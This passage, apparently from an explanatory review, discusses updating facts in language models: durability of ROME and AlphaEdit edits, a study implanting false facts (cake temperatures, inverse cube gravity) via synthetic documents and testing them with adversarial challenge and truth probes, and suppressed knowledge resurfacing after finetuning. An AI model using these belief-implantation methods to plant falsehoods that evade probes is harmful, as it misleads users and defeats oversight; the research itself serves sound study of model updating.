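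An edit that wears off might therefore leave the model naming the lira as Croatia's currency, and a developer who checks only for the kuna, the old answer, would miss this. But the old answer can return, as it did in 8 to 17 percent of cases when Nguyen and colleagues trained an updated model on further facts. The results may differ because ROME drives the old answer's probability almost to zero and ordinary fine-tuning does not.

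The two studies disagree about whether freezing some layers during later training preserves an edit. Wen and Zhang found that edits lasted as well as other knowledge if later training changed only layers far from the edited one. But when Cheng and colleagues trained only the unedited layers of Llama 2, the success rate of 1,000 edits fell to 60 percent, compared with 91 percent when they trained every layer. They think training fewer layers forces a larger change in each. Until somebody resolves this, repeating the edit after each round of training is safer than relying on frozen layers.

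### Whether the new fact governs reasoning

A model may say "euro" whenever it is asked about Croatia's currency and still write software for a Zagreb ticket machine that charges in kuna. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tests for this kind of inconsistency. It defines belief depth as the extent to which an implanted fact affects related tasks, holds up when challenged, and resembles genuine knowledge in the model's internal activity.

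Researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared prompting the model with a persuasive instruction, editing it with AlphaEdit, and training it on synthetic documents. For the training, a language model wrote about 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other texts as if the fact were true, and the researchers mixed these with as many ordinary web pages. Most of the tests involved the fact only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules in a commercial kitchen, or estimating what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment.

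The model usually worked from the implanted fact with the prompt or the synthetic documents, but generally not with AlphaEdit. The AlphaEdit edits often changed only one aspect or consequence of the fact, and making more edits for each fact didn't reliably help. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit because it swaps one short answer for another, so Slocum and colleagues had to break detailed stories into many single sentences. Croatia's change of currency fits into one sentence.

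They then told each model that its recent training had contained something false, asked it to find the error in a text, and had another model argue against it for four turns. The models often abandoned beliefs that came only from the prompt but mostly kept those from synthetic documents, except where they contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Giving Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, more time to think made no consistent difference.

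Plausibility also affected the results for internal activity. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods but not the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's training cutoff. Most real updates belong in this favourable group because they are true, plausible and recent.

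With 40,000 documents in each set, a diverse set was much better at changing the model's reasoning on related subjects than a set made up only of paraphrases. Both sets taught the model to answer direct questions about equally well, so a developer who tests an update only by asking for the new fact will miss this difference. Writing the documents costs roughly 16 to 80 dollars per fact, which is affordable for important facts.

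*Believe It or Not* found that standard probes classified the original belief as false after training on synthetic documents. That would be right for "Croatia uses the kuna" but wrong for "Croatia used the kuna in 2015". The experiment had no dated statements like the second, so it doesn't show whether the model would still treat them as true. Synthetic documents could easily include such statements, for example in an article about the changeover or an old invoice with a note on conversion, but somebody would have to test whether the model then distinguishes what used to be true from what is true now.

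### Whether suppression is enough for an outdated fact

One argument for accepting suppression is that someone who asks an assistant about prices in Split isn't trying to trick it into naming the kuna, which is no secret anyway. Most of the prompts in the Microsoft study imitate an adversary, but an outdated currency doesn't have one. Removal would also do harm, because a model must retain information about the kuna to answer correctly about 2015. Such a model ought to fail any test that requires the information to be unrecoverable.

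A fact that is only withheld can also return without anyone trying to recover it. Companies routinely train a model further for their own purposes and lower its precision before release. If the old answer returns after training on unrelated text, as it did for nearly half of the facts with GradDiff, a company can revive it without knowing that it was ever there. Users can also revive it by accident, because ordinary work often involves questions that require several steps or use another name for the subject. *The Unlearning Mirage* (Shah, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that such questions can bring back supposedly forgotten information.

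A model that only withholds outdated medical advice could still give it in response to a different request. In 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force advised people aged 60 or over not to start taking daily aspirin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke. Its 2016 guidance had left the decision open for some people in their sixties. Suppose a doctor asks an updated model for the current advice, and it answers correctly. The doctor then asks it to draft a care plan for a 65-year-old with high blood pressure, and it works through the patient's risks and adds aspirin, as many older articles would have done. The second request didn't mention the guideline, so it didn't trigger the suppression. Deleting the 2016 advice from the model altogether would create a different problem, because a doctor reviewing a patient's records needs to know why a colleague prescribed aspirin in 2017.

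Suppression of the old fact should depend on the date a request concerns, and should cover tasks as well as replies. For a currency or an office-holder, a developer can reasonably accept this without making the old fact unrecoverable. For medical guidance, the developer should also train the model on varied documents that apply the new advice, then test it in the form people will use. This means fine-tuning a copy on unrelated text, reducing the precision of its weights, and having it write care plans for patients today as well as explain decisions from 2017. If aspirin reappears in the new plans, the update has failed, even if the model still states the 2022 guideline correctly.
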